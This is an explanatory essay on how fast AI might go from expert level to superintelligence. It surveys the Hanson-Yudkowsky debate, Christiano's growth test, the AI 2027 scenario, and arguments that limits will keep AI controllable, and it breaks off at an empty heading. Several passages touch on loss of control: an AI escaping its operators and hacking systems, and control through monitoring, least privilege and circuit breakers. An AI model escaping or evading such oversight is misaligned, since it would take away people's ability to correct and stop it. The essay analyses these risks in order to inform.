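# Fast AI takeoff or a decade of powerful but controllable AI before superintelligence

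## What the disagreement is about

Takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence (AI) that roughly matches human experts to superintelligence. Forecasters disagree about how long it will last and what the world will look like in the meantime. Some expect superintelligence within months of the first AI that matches human experts. Others expect years, perhaps decades, in which AI does a large share of the world's work while people can still direct it, correct it and switch it off. A slower takeoff would give governments and companies time to test safeguards on weaker systems, pass laws and adjust to the loss of jobs, whereas in a takeoff lasting months they would have to rely on whatever they had already prepared.

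Expert-level AI does almost all intellectual work at least as well as top human experts, but is not far better than them. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at practically every intellectual task. The intermediate period is the years when AI is powerful enough to transform the economy but is not superintelligent and remains under human control. This period could end without superintelligence if people lose control of expert-level AI first. Real systems don't fit these definitions neatly, since an AI may outdo most mathematicians and still fail at tasks that an office clerk finds easy.

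The speed of takeoff is separate from its start date. One forecaster may expect expert-level AI in 2028 and superintelligence only in 2045, while another may expect both to arrive in the same month, in 2060 or later.

### From Good to Bostrom

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could design better ones still. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", in a passage reprinted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. The phrase now means rapidly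 accelerating AI progress driven by AI doing AI research. Recursive self-improvement is a related but weaker term, which means only that AI systems help make better AI systems, at whatever pace.

Good's argument implies that machines will design increasingly capable successors, but it doesn't establish how fast. If the first generation takes a year to design its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into two years. This mathematical extreme is called singular growth. If each generation instead takes twice as long as the one before, because the easy improvements have run out, machines still improve their successors, but progress slows down.

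In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the speed of AI takeoff in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. They used "foom" for an AI raising its own abilities very quickly, and the word is still used for the most abrupt kind of takeoff. Yudkowsky argued that natural selection built brains and brains built science, but in each case the process doing the improving stayed nearly the same. Scientists, for example, have never rewired their own brains. He thought an AI that could rewrite its own code could change that process too, so every improvement could also make it better at improving itself. In Hanson's summary, Yudkowsky guessed that a single AI could go from weak and unnoticed to strong enough to take over the world within a few weeks.

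Hanson answered with an imaginary company, UberTool, which develops tools that help improve one another, keeps the results to itself and then suddenly comes to dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who set out such a plan in 1962 and demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an astonished audience in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson argued that this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He did not think even twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's power, would be enough for one AI to take over the world, since together they would multiply its power only about a millionfold.

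Hanson extrapolated from the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry. He estimated that after the next such jump, the world economy would double every month, which would make it about 4,000 times larger in a year. His greatest disagreement with Yudkowsky was about locality, meaning whether one project could pull far ahead of everybody else.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted the possibilities by duration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in a study for the research group AI Impacts, gives the categories: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom also offered a simple equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the relevant chapter, reproduces:

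Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

In Bostrom's model, the rate at which a system improves is the effort that goes into improving it (optimization power) divided by how hard it is to improve (recalcitrance). An AI that works on its own design increases optimization power, while running out of easy ideas increases recalcitrance. Much of the later argument is about which of the two grows faster. The labels have changed meaning since 2014. A fast takeoff now usually means one that lasts from days to about a year or two, which includes much of what Bostrom called moderate.

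### Christiano's test

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of slow takeoff that future statisticians could check, which Kokotajlo quotes in full. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The same ratio applies at other scales, so an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year doubling. If output grows at a steady annual rate g and doubles in T years, then (1 + g)^T = 2, which gives the following growth rates.

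| Time for world output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% |
| 16 years | 4.4% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*; Yudkowsky used a figure of sixteen years in the 2008 debate. By these figures, growth in a "slow" takeoff would be four to seven times as fast as today's. The world economy has never grown nearly that fast, even in the industrial era, its fastest period so far. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much research on AI risk, sets the threshold for "explosive growth" at 30% a year, which doubles output in about 2.6 years. Growth in Christiano's slow takeoff starts just below that threshold and then exceeds it.

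Kokotajlo checked whether economic growth has ever accelerated faster than slow in this relative sense. He searched estimates of gross world product for times when output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled within four times as many. He found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in a thousand years after never having doubled within four thousand, and a probable case between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify. Estimates of Stone Age output are very sparse, so these two cases are weak evidence, but the more recent record supports acceleration that gives some warning.

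Christiano sketched one possible path of this kind in *Hyperbolic growth*, with successive doublings of world output taking 20 years, then 10, 5, 2, 1 and finally half a year. The last four doublings multiply output sixteenfold in eight and a half years. He added that he had little idea whether the acceleration would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075, which shows that someone can have a view on the shape of a takeoff but almost none on its date.

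The sooner someone expects the economy to double in a single year, the less room is left for a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense. If the first one-year doubling began in January 2029, the four-year doubling would have to start by January 2025 to finish first. With growth of about 3% a year in 2025 and 2026, the economy would then have to grow by about 37% a year in 2027 and 2028.

Christiano expected a gradual takeoff because a somewhat worse version precedes almost every powerful technology, and a somewhat worse AI would already change the world nearly as much. Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay line by line in September 2021 (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He agreed that precursors exist but denied that they have proportionate effects. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not flying machines that were merely 80% slower. No earlier cryptocurrency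 with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth of its transactions. He also argued that regulation and slow adoption would keep middling AI from affecting the growth figures. He mainly expected economic growth to stay near 5% a year until a superintelligence killed everyone, without output first doubling in a four-year period.

Much of the exchange was about chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky argued that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee's brain produced a species that builds nuclear plants, so capability can leap when its ingredients change only a little. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI developers select directly for usefulness and would pick up such gains as soon as they could. Yudkowsky conceded that the curve of progress should look somewhat different when developers aim at general ability, but insisted that the human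 case still proves that widely general designs exist to be found. Christiano's reply weakens the analogy as evidence for a leap, but it doesn't show that progress will be smooth, because developers can select only among designs they have already discovered.

Christiano made the same kind of argument about self-improvement: before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky answered with an analogy to nuclear chain reactions, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. The multiplication factor is the size of one generation divided by the size of the one before. At a factor of 0.999, ten thousand generations shrink the number of neutrons by a factor of about 22,000. At 1.001, they increase it by about as much. A gradual change in design can therefore turn a reaction that dies out into one that runs away. The analogy doesn't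 show how quickly AI research would move from well below such a threshold to well above it. If that took several years, most of what Christiano predicted would still happen. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

### Speed, smoothness and economic effect

Debates about takeoff are confusing partly because "fast" and "slow" can refer to several things, including speed (how much more capable AI becomes per month or year) and continuity (whether capability climbs smoothly or jumps). The textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, treats these two as separate factors. Progress can be fast without jumping, and *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps at the scale of a millimetre but is still very steep. The essay reports researcher Tom Davidson's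 estimate that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, to 100%, and that significantly superhuman systems will follow within a year. People have called this smooth forecast a slow takeoff, but it is fast as the term is now used, because AI goes from expert level to superintelligence in about a year.

A further question is how much the economy changes before superintelligence, and growth statistics are a poor guide to the other two questions. The essay *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. In a made-up example, AI accounts for 1 unit of output out of 100 and quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total output rises by 6% in the first year, 14% in the second, 42% in the third and 113% in the fourth. Over the four years ending with the third, it grows by only 79%.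 The economy therefore doubles in one year without first doubling over four, so its takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, although the AI sector grew at the same rate throughout.

Output could also climb steeply while AI capability stood still. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, firms could spend a decade working out how to use existing systems. A long intermediate period of this kind would require adoption but no breakthrough.

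The economic question matters because its answer determines what people will see before superintelligence arrives. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* argues that if weaker AI transforms the world first, there is time to test systems just below human level and to involve governments, but many firms and states compete to shape the outcome and nobody is really in control. It argues that in a sudden takeoff, whoever builds the first superintelligence has no competitors and has to get its design right without having practised on anything similar.

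### How researchers measure progress

World output may lag behind AI progress, so researchers also measure AI directly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks and then runs models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model takes.

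The research institute Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Using many benchmarks makes it possible to compare old and new models even when the new ones solve nearly everything on the older tests. The scale has no natural zero, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

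Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a level that took 100 units of training compute last year takes 25 this year, efficiency has quadrupled. Efficiency matters for takeoff because better ideas can raise it without more chips, and an AI that does research would supply such ideas.

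### Three positions

Proponents of a fast takeoff expect expert-level AI to speed up AI research so much that superintelligence follows within months, or at most a year or two. Sceptics expect technical and economic limits to keep AI powerful but bounded, and under human control, for many years. Advocates of deliberate delay believe governments should prolong the period of controllable AI before superintelligence, as the 2026 scenario "AI 2040: Plan A" proposes.

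## The case for a fast takeoff

People who expect a fast takeoff start from the fact that an AI can be copied. Educating one top human researcher takes decades, but a developer can train an AI in months and then run as many copies as its chips allow. Once a single copy can do AI research as well as a human expert, a company with a few thousand research staff could have the equivalent of millions of researchers without hiring anyone.

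### From one AI researcher to millions

The figure of millions comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also signed it. AI models write text in small pieces called tokens, and OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about ten trillion of them a day. On a test of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. Dividing ten trillion by 500,000 gives the daily output of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

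This calculation assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models. An AI that has to think for ten times as long to match an expert would provide a tenth as many researchers. The calculation also uses all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, which would leave nothing for customers. But even 5% of that capacity would provide about a million researchers, while frontier AI companies now employ only thousands.

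The copies would have other advantages too. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes AI workers that think sixty times as fast as people. Each copy could share what it learned with the others. A company could fill every post with copies of whichever AI was best at the job, whereas a human organisation must train each newcomer separately.

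Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work. AI research happens mostly on computers, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies have more data on their own work than on anyone else's. They also have a strong commercial reason to automate it.

A thousand times as many researchers wouldn't make progress a thousand times as fast, because they would duplicate one another's work and compete for the same chips. Chan and colleagues argue that the gain could still be large, since AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. But the first few thousand researchers may contribute far more than the next million, so the effect of losing researchers may be a poor guide to the effect of adding them.

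The second half of the argument is that the AI workforce would expand itself. Better chips have long helped engineers design better chips, but people still did most of the design work, and their numbers grew slowly. If AI did all the research, each improvement in efficiency would let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Chan and colleagues calculate that even today's rate of improvement would then enlarge the workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

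### Three feedback loops

The fastest of the feedback loops runs through software. AI systems that do research find better training methods, data or code, the company uses them to build a better model, and that model joins the research. The loop needs AI capable of the research and enough chips to run it and test its ideas, but no new hardware. One turn could take a few months, since large training runs now last three months or more. It could take less time if developers improve an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch.

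The software loop speeds up only if doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. Tom Davidson of the Oxford research institute Forethought estimated in March 2025 that the loop would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one, and possibly as many as ten. The number of AIs that a given set of chips can run has been growing more than threefold a year, so 80,000 Hours calculates that three years' growth in one would turn 10 million digital workers into about 270 million, each of them also more capable. Eventually the easy improvements to algorithms would run out, and this loop would slow down before the others.

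Better chip designs form a slower loop. AI already helps engineers design chips, and a better chip can run more AI, which can then work on the next design. But factories must first make the chips in quantity, and data centres must install them. Chan and colleagues estimate that the cycles of manufacturing and construction take years. A new design that suits existing factories avoids part of that delay. The gains from each turn of the loop have been large in the past. According to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip grew a millionfold.

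The third loop adds more factories, and eventually robots to build and staff them. If a chip costs $2 an hour to run and does work worth $20 or more, its owner has a strong incentive to buy another. Production of AI chips already doubles about once a year. Much faster growth would require robots that can build factories, solar panels, power lines and more robots. Carmakers build about 90 million cars a year, and 80,000 Hours estimates that their plants could instead make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots.

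Each cycle of this loop takes as long as reproducing the whole chain of production, and nobody knows how short that time could become. 80,000 Hours points out that fruit flies copy a brain and a working body in about a week. This shows that very fast reproduction is physically possible, but it doesn't help much in predicting how soon a chip factory could do anything similar.

The case for a fast takeoff depends almost entirely on the software loop. According to 80,000 Hours, forecasters who expect a fast takeoff estimate that the intelligence explosion would take three to twelve months. They think the world outside the data centre might look much as it does today until the explosion was nearly over. Forecasters who expect a slower takeoff mostly rely on the chip and robot loops, which they think would accelerate over five to twenty years.

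### AI 2027

The best-known worked example of that loop is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., April 2025), a scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that concentrates on building AI to speed up its own research. In early 2026, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without its AI assistants. By January 2027, they improve three times as fast.

AI 2027 describes a scenario in which a company called OpenBrain has a superhuman coder by March 2027. It runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. Algorithmic progress rises to only four times its normal speed, because experiments still take time and chips, and people still choose which ones to run. The company then uses its AI coders to build training exercises that teach AI to make those choices. Algorithmic progress reaches 10 times its normal speed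 in June, 25 times in August and 50 times in September, when 300,000 copies think about 50 times as fast as people and make a year's progress in algorithms every week. Superintelligence arrives in December.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, set out the reasoning behind these dates. They divided the path into four milestones:

- A superhuman coder does all the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. On 5% of its compute, the company can run 30 copies for every human researcher.
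- A superhuman AI researcher does the same for the whole job, including the choice of experiments.
- A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human researcher by twice the margin by which that person exceeds the company's median researcher.
- Superintelligence has a similar margin over the best professionals in every intellectual task.

For each gap, they first estimated how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI help or additional compute, and then how much AI would speed up the work.

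| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Median forecast (80% interval) | Years for humans alone to reach the next milestone | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 19 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 95 | 250 |
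| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | – | 2,000 |

The speed-up grows exponentially while the AI crosses a gap. If humans alone would need H years, and the speed-up rises from a to b on the way, the crossing takes

T = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

years. For the first gap that is 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5, or about 0.40 years. The second gap takes about 0.30 years and the third 0.16. Together they take about ten months, in which AI does what would have taken people 118 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's full simulation, which also accounts for the uncertainty in each number, gives a median of about a year. Takeoff proper starts later than the superhuman coder, when AI matches human experts. Counted from the superhuman AI researcher, it lasts four months in the scenario and about nine by the median dates.

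Most of the result comes from the assumed speed-ups. To estimate the speed-up from a superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways nearly free coding could save time. A company could use all its chips on its best project, which they guessed would make research 1.5 to 3 times as fast. It could also run smaller experiments, waste less compute on bugs and test several things at once. They multiplied these guesses together, made a small deduction because copies of the coder share the same blind spots, and got 5.8, which they rounded down to 5.

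The figure of 25 for the superhuman researcher relies partly on surveys. A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast has a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they could work with a tenth of their compute, and their median answer was 60% of normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for frontier work, which needs more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% is about 7. They multiplied this by 3 for the extra copies and by 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best, then roughly halved the result to account for lack of diversity, which gave 26. A larger survey of people at AI companies could easily change that number by a factor of two or three. Kokotajlo and Lifland also tried listing the separate gains, as they had for the coder, but set aside the result of 417 because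 it seemed too high.

Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that their forecast is very uncertain. They estimate that the last gap would take humans 95 years to close, with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million years. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast depends substantially on intuitive judgement. According to the scenario, the events of 2027 could unfold up to about five times slower or faster. At the slow end they would take about five years, long enough for an intermediate period. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, forecasts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than it did before, though a later start does not by itself make takeoff slower.

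The speed-ups also don't show how far progress can go. If human researchers would run out of possible improvements in five to ten years, AI working at 100 times their speed would run out in 18 to 37 days, and progress would then level off. The scenario works only if more than a century's worth of human research remains to be done on roughly the same chips.

### A century of progress in a decade

A fast takeoff would matter more if superintelligence then sped up the rest of science. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Their argument depends on how quickly the combined research effort of people and machines grows.

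Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI research effort grows with the number of AIs that companies can run at a given level of ability, and MacAskill and Moorhouse put that growth at about 25-fold a year. The compute available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of compute runs about ten times as many AIs as the year before. As evidence for the tenfold figure, they cite falling prices. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens when it came out in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04.

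At first this growth changes little, because AI contributes only a small part of all research. Suppose AI and human research effort become equal, at 1 unit each, and the trend continues for another year. Human effort is then still about 1 unit, but AI effort is 25, so the total has risen from 2 to 26. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this understates the change, because companies could use some of the gains to make each AI researcher smarter, and exceptional human researchers are sometimes hundreds of times as productive as their colleagues.

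They expect these trends to slow. They think the largest training runs will grow about another 10,000-fold before they run short of electricity and other inputs, and that algorithmic efficiency will improve another 1,000-fold. Together, these gains would multiply to ten-million-fold over a decade, or about fivefold a year, compared with more than tenfold a year recently. They still expect a century's worth of progress in a decade if the software loop never takes hold, and even if companies stop adding compute soon.

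To show what this would feel like, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten. The first test of an atomic bomb then comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. But people would not think or negotiate ten times as fast. Mathematics and computer science could also speed up more than drug trials and particle physics, which would still depend on slow experiments.

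The inference from research effort to technological progress is less certain than the growth figures, because 13 times the effort might produce much less than 13 times the results. A century of technological progress in a decade is also compatible with a long period before superintelligence, because millions of copies of an AI that stayed at expert level and under human control could still transform technology over those ten years.

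### A new kind of algorithm

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects a fast takeoff for a different reason. He doubts that large language models, the type of AI behind today's chatbots, will ever reach superintelligence. He thinks it will come from an undiscovered algorithm closer to the one in the human brain. He sees the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as a fairly uniform learning system, and the plan for the whole brain fits into a small genome. Humans evolved that brain on the African savannah and later used the same design to invent farming, computers and rockets. He infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core.

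Byrnes guesses that such an AI could learn to think at human level and speed on about one gaming graphics chip, even when trained from scratch, and that the training would take a couple of weeks. Most of the work would come before the algorithm could do anything that language models can't. He allows up to 30 person-years of research, and zero to two calendar years, to get from that point to superintelligence. A single training run might even be enough. In terms of Bostrom's equation, *AI 2027* describes a huge research effort that overcomes increasingly hard problems, while Byrnes thinks the problems will be easy once somebody has the right idea. His route therefore doesn't require AI to do any AI research, and it leaves almost no intermediate period. It would also be hard to regulate, because tens of thousands of groups could afford the chips.

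Researchers who expect more warning reply that a new kind of algorithm would be weak and inefficient at first. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, some company would probably use a much larger cluster to train a version that could automate big parts of AI research. Developers would also try to combine the new method with language models, so its first benefits would be improvements to existing products. Language models have a core simple enough to explain in about 30 pages, yet they took years of work to reach their current abilities.

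Byrnes answers that brain-like learning doesn't work by imitating human text, so adding imitation would hinder it. Until such a system was nearly finished, it would do nothing that language models didn't already do better, and few people would notice it. He also asks what could hold progress back for years once the system is impressive but not yet superhuman.

The reply to that question is that compute could limit the speed. A rough estimate from Go-playing programs is that a system needs 30 to 300 times as much compute to get from the level of a skilled player to far beyond the best human. If the first impressive version already filled a large data centre, a 300-fold increase would take years of construction or algorithmic improvement. If it ran on a few chips, a company with a data centre could supply the increase at once. The dispute therefore depends on how efficient the first versions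 would be, which no experiment can settle before somebody finds the algorithm. Commercial incentives suggest they would be inefficient, since companies with huge clusters have good reason to try a promising method before anyone has refined it. But a new method that took a year or two to pass through the human range would still produce a fast takeoff.

### The September 2026 paper

In a paper published on 28 September 2026, Chan and colleagues say they expect AI to automate most AI research, and possibly all of it, within a few years. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling about every three months, AI will be able to carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

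At present, better software doubles algorithmic efficiency about every 4.5 months. Their central estimate, based on past data on how much progress additional research has produced, is that after full automation each doubling would take only about 76% as long as the one before. After some 17 months, efficiency would have doubled nine times, making it about 500 times as high, and progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. That is about one doubling short of the 1,000-fold improvement that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect over a whole decade.

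The result holds only if research keeps producing gains at the historical rate and nothing else slows progress. The data on that rate come from three fields of AI research, and in two of them the margin of error includes rates at which progress would fade. The data also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains that economists credit to better ideas may have depended on more chips. In that case, software alone would achieve less.

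Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute as mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, but it might if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress, and no data on which research tasks will be hard to automate. Progress in fields such as biology may also depend on slow and costly results from the physical world.

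They therefore claim only that there is a "coherent pathway" to an explosion that fits the existing evidence. In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) reported for the news site Axios that they consider an explosion far from certain. They add that AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time. But because the stakes are so high, they want governments to require companies to report how much of their research AI is doing, and to develop ways of slowing that work down before an explosion begins.

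## The case that limits will make the intermediate period long

Some researchers expect a long intermediate period even without a treaty or pause. They think an AI that performs well in a laboratory gains power over the world slowly, because companies must turn it into products, people must learn to use them, and organisations must change how they work. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published two weeks after *AI 2027*. They expect AI's effects to be profound, but they call it "normal" because they think it will spread through society over decades, as electricity and the internet did.

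### From invention to adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new method to its effects on society into four stages, each with its own speed limit. The software examples below come from Narayanan's talk at the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example from software | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Researchers need new ideas and lessons from real use |
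| Product development | AI code editors | Products must be reliable as well as capable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Organisations, training and laws must change |

Adaptation is the slowest stage. Narayanan's keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) illustrates this with the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced the central steam engine with electric power and changed nothing else, which brought little benefit. They took 40 years to learn that electricity could carry power to any part of the building, which let them arrange the machines along an assembly line. Narayanan thinks AI will need a similar reorganisation, and that it has hardly begun even among programmers, who adopted AI early.

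Unreliability largely explains the gap between a capable model and a useful product. Suppose two AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, each succeed 70% of the time. One always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, so a firm can hand those over. The other fails unpredictably at any task three times in ten, so it would complete ten tasks in a row less than 3% of the time. Both would score 70% on the benchmarks that Narayanan's group examined. When the group tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, accuracy had risen dramatically, but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

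AI products can go unused even after they are released. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reported in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. OpenAI removed this obstacle quickly. With GPT-5, it made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose sharply. But a company can't change hospital procedures or professional licensing so easily. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the people involved know the problems this delay causes.

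### Control by ordinary means

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep control of advanced AI without first solving alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that match human ones. They say control doesn't look particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough, and the methods they list come from ordinary engineering. Operators can audit and monitor a system, restrict its access to what its current task requires (least privilege), and install circuit breakers that stop it when its behaviour crosses a set limit. For critical software, they can prove mathematically that a program meets its specification.

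Kapoor and Narayanan consider the economic and safety arguments largely independent, so a reader can accept one without the other. The journalist Derek Thompson did so in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026). He accepted that AI was changing the job market slowly, but thought its dangers in hacking and biology could justify extraordinary government restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. They conceded that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change. They would rely on resilience instead, for example by paying people to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

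That concession also matters for loss of control. An AI that escaped its operators could break into computers without waiting for any firm to adopt it, just as a human attacker could. Slow diffusion would limit only what people chose to do with AI, so protection against an AI acting on its own would depend on the safeguards. Narayanan answers that society shouldn't give AI such power in the first place. He thinks a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be a disaster for democracy, whether or not the AI is aligned. But that makes the long intermediate period partly a political goal, and Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction".

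### Experiments and tacit knowledge

In many fields, progress depends on things that computation can't supply. Narayanan's main example is medicine, where the hard part of developing a treatment is the clinical trials. These often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. If an AI designed a perfect cancer drug in an afternoon, doctors would still have to give it to patients and wait to see who lived longer. Other fields may have little room for improvement. For example, no intelligence could predict the exact weather a year ahead, because small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow until they make the forecast useless.

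Doctors, lawyers and technicians also learned much of what they know through practice, and nobody wrote it down. An AI trained on text has to acquire this knowledge some other way, perhaps by working alongside them, which regulations may forbid until it has been shown to be reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that AI can explain a procedure for making biological weapons, but an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

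The argument from experiments is strong for medicine but much weaker for the software loop, because AI research happens mostly on computers and doesn't need patients. Even in medicine, a thousand drug trials can run at the same time, so better candidates could bring many more cures after the first decade if each trial still took as long as it does now. Governments can also change some of the rules, though not the time a disease takes to develop.

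### Erdil and Besiroglu's longer timelines

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who formerly ran Epoch AI, base their case on economics. In an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, they put artificial general intelligence about three decades away. Both believe AI will transform the economy, and they had just founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI can do every job that can be done remotely, with a 30% chance of this happening within ten years. He estimated that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year from such work. He used that sum as a measurable threshold for the annual revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, which would reach it in seven or eight years at its recent growth rate.

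Erdil expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000. In his preferred projection, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. Starting from about $150 billion a year, Nvidia would need seven doublings to reach $20 trillion. If the first took a year and each later one took 1/0.7 times as long as the one before, all seven would take

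1 + 1.43 + 2.04 + ... + 8.50 ≈ 26 years.

After three years, Nvidia's revenue would be eight times as high with no slowdown and about five times as high with one, so a few years of strong growth can't show which projection is right. Full automation could also arrive while revenue is still far below the $20 trillion threshold, because AI might do all this work for much less than people now earn.

Erdil's second estimate assumes that a human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second, and that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the people it replaces. All of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could together perform about 4 × 10^21 calculations a second, only as many as four million brains. If the price of computing keeps falling at its present rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on it, total computing power in 20 years would be about ten times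 that of all human brains.

That would be a serious obstacle to automating office work worldwide in the next few years, but a much smaller one to automating an AI company. By Erdil's own figures, a company with a twentieth of Nvidia's chips at the end of 2024 would have had the equivalent of 200,000 brains, far more than the number of people it employs.

His reasons for doubting a software-driven explosion therefore matter more for takeoff. He thinks research involves so much messy detail that AI won't automate it much sooner than other remote work, and that experiments will run short of compute and data. He calls these arguments "not very strong". He gives about a 10% chance that, for at least a few months in the next decade, algorithms will improve ten times as fast as before while the world's computing power no more than doubles.

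Erdil does think a broader economic explosion is plausible. Once AI has automated much of the economy, it could build factories and chips as well as do research, and growth could accelerate enormously. But he expects most of the delay to come before AI can do all remote work. He therefore predicts decades of increasingly useful AI, but his argument doesn't show that getting from expert-level AI to superintelligence will be slow.

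### A laboratory can automate itself first

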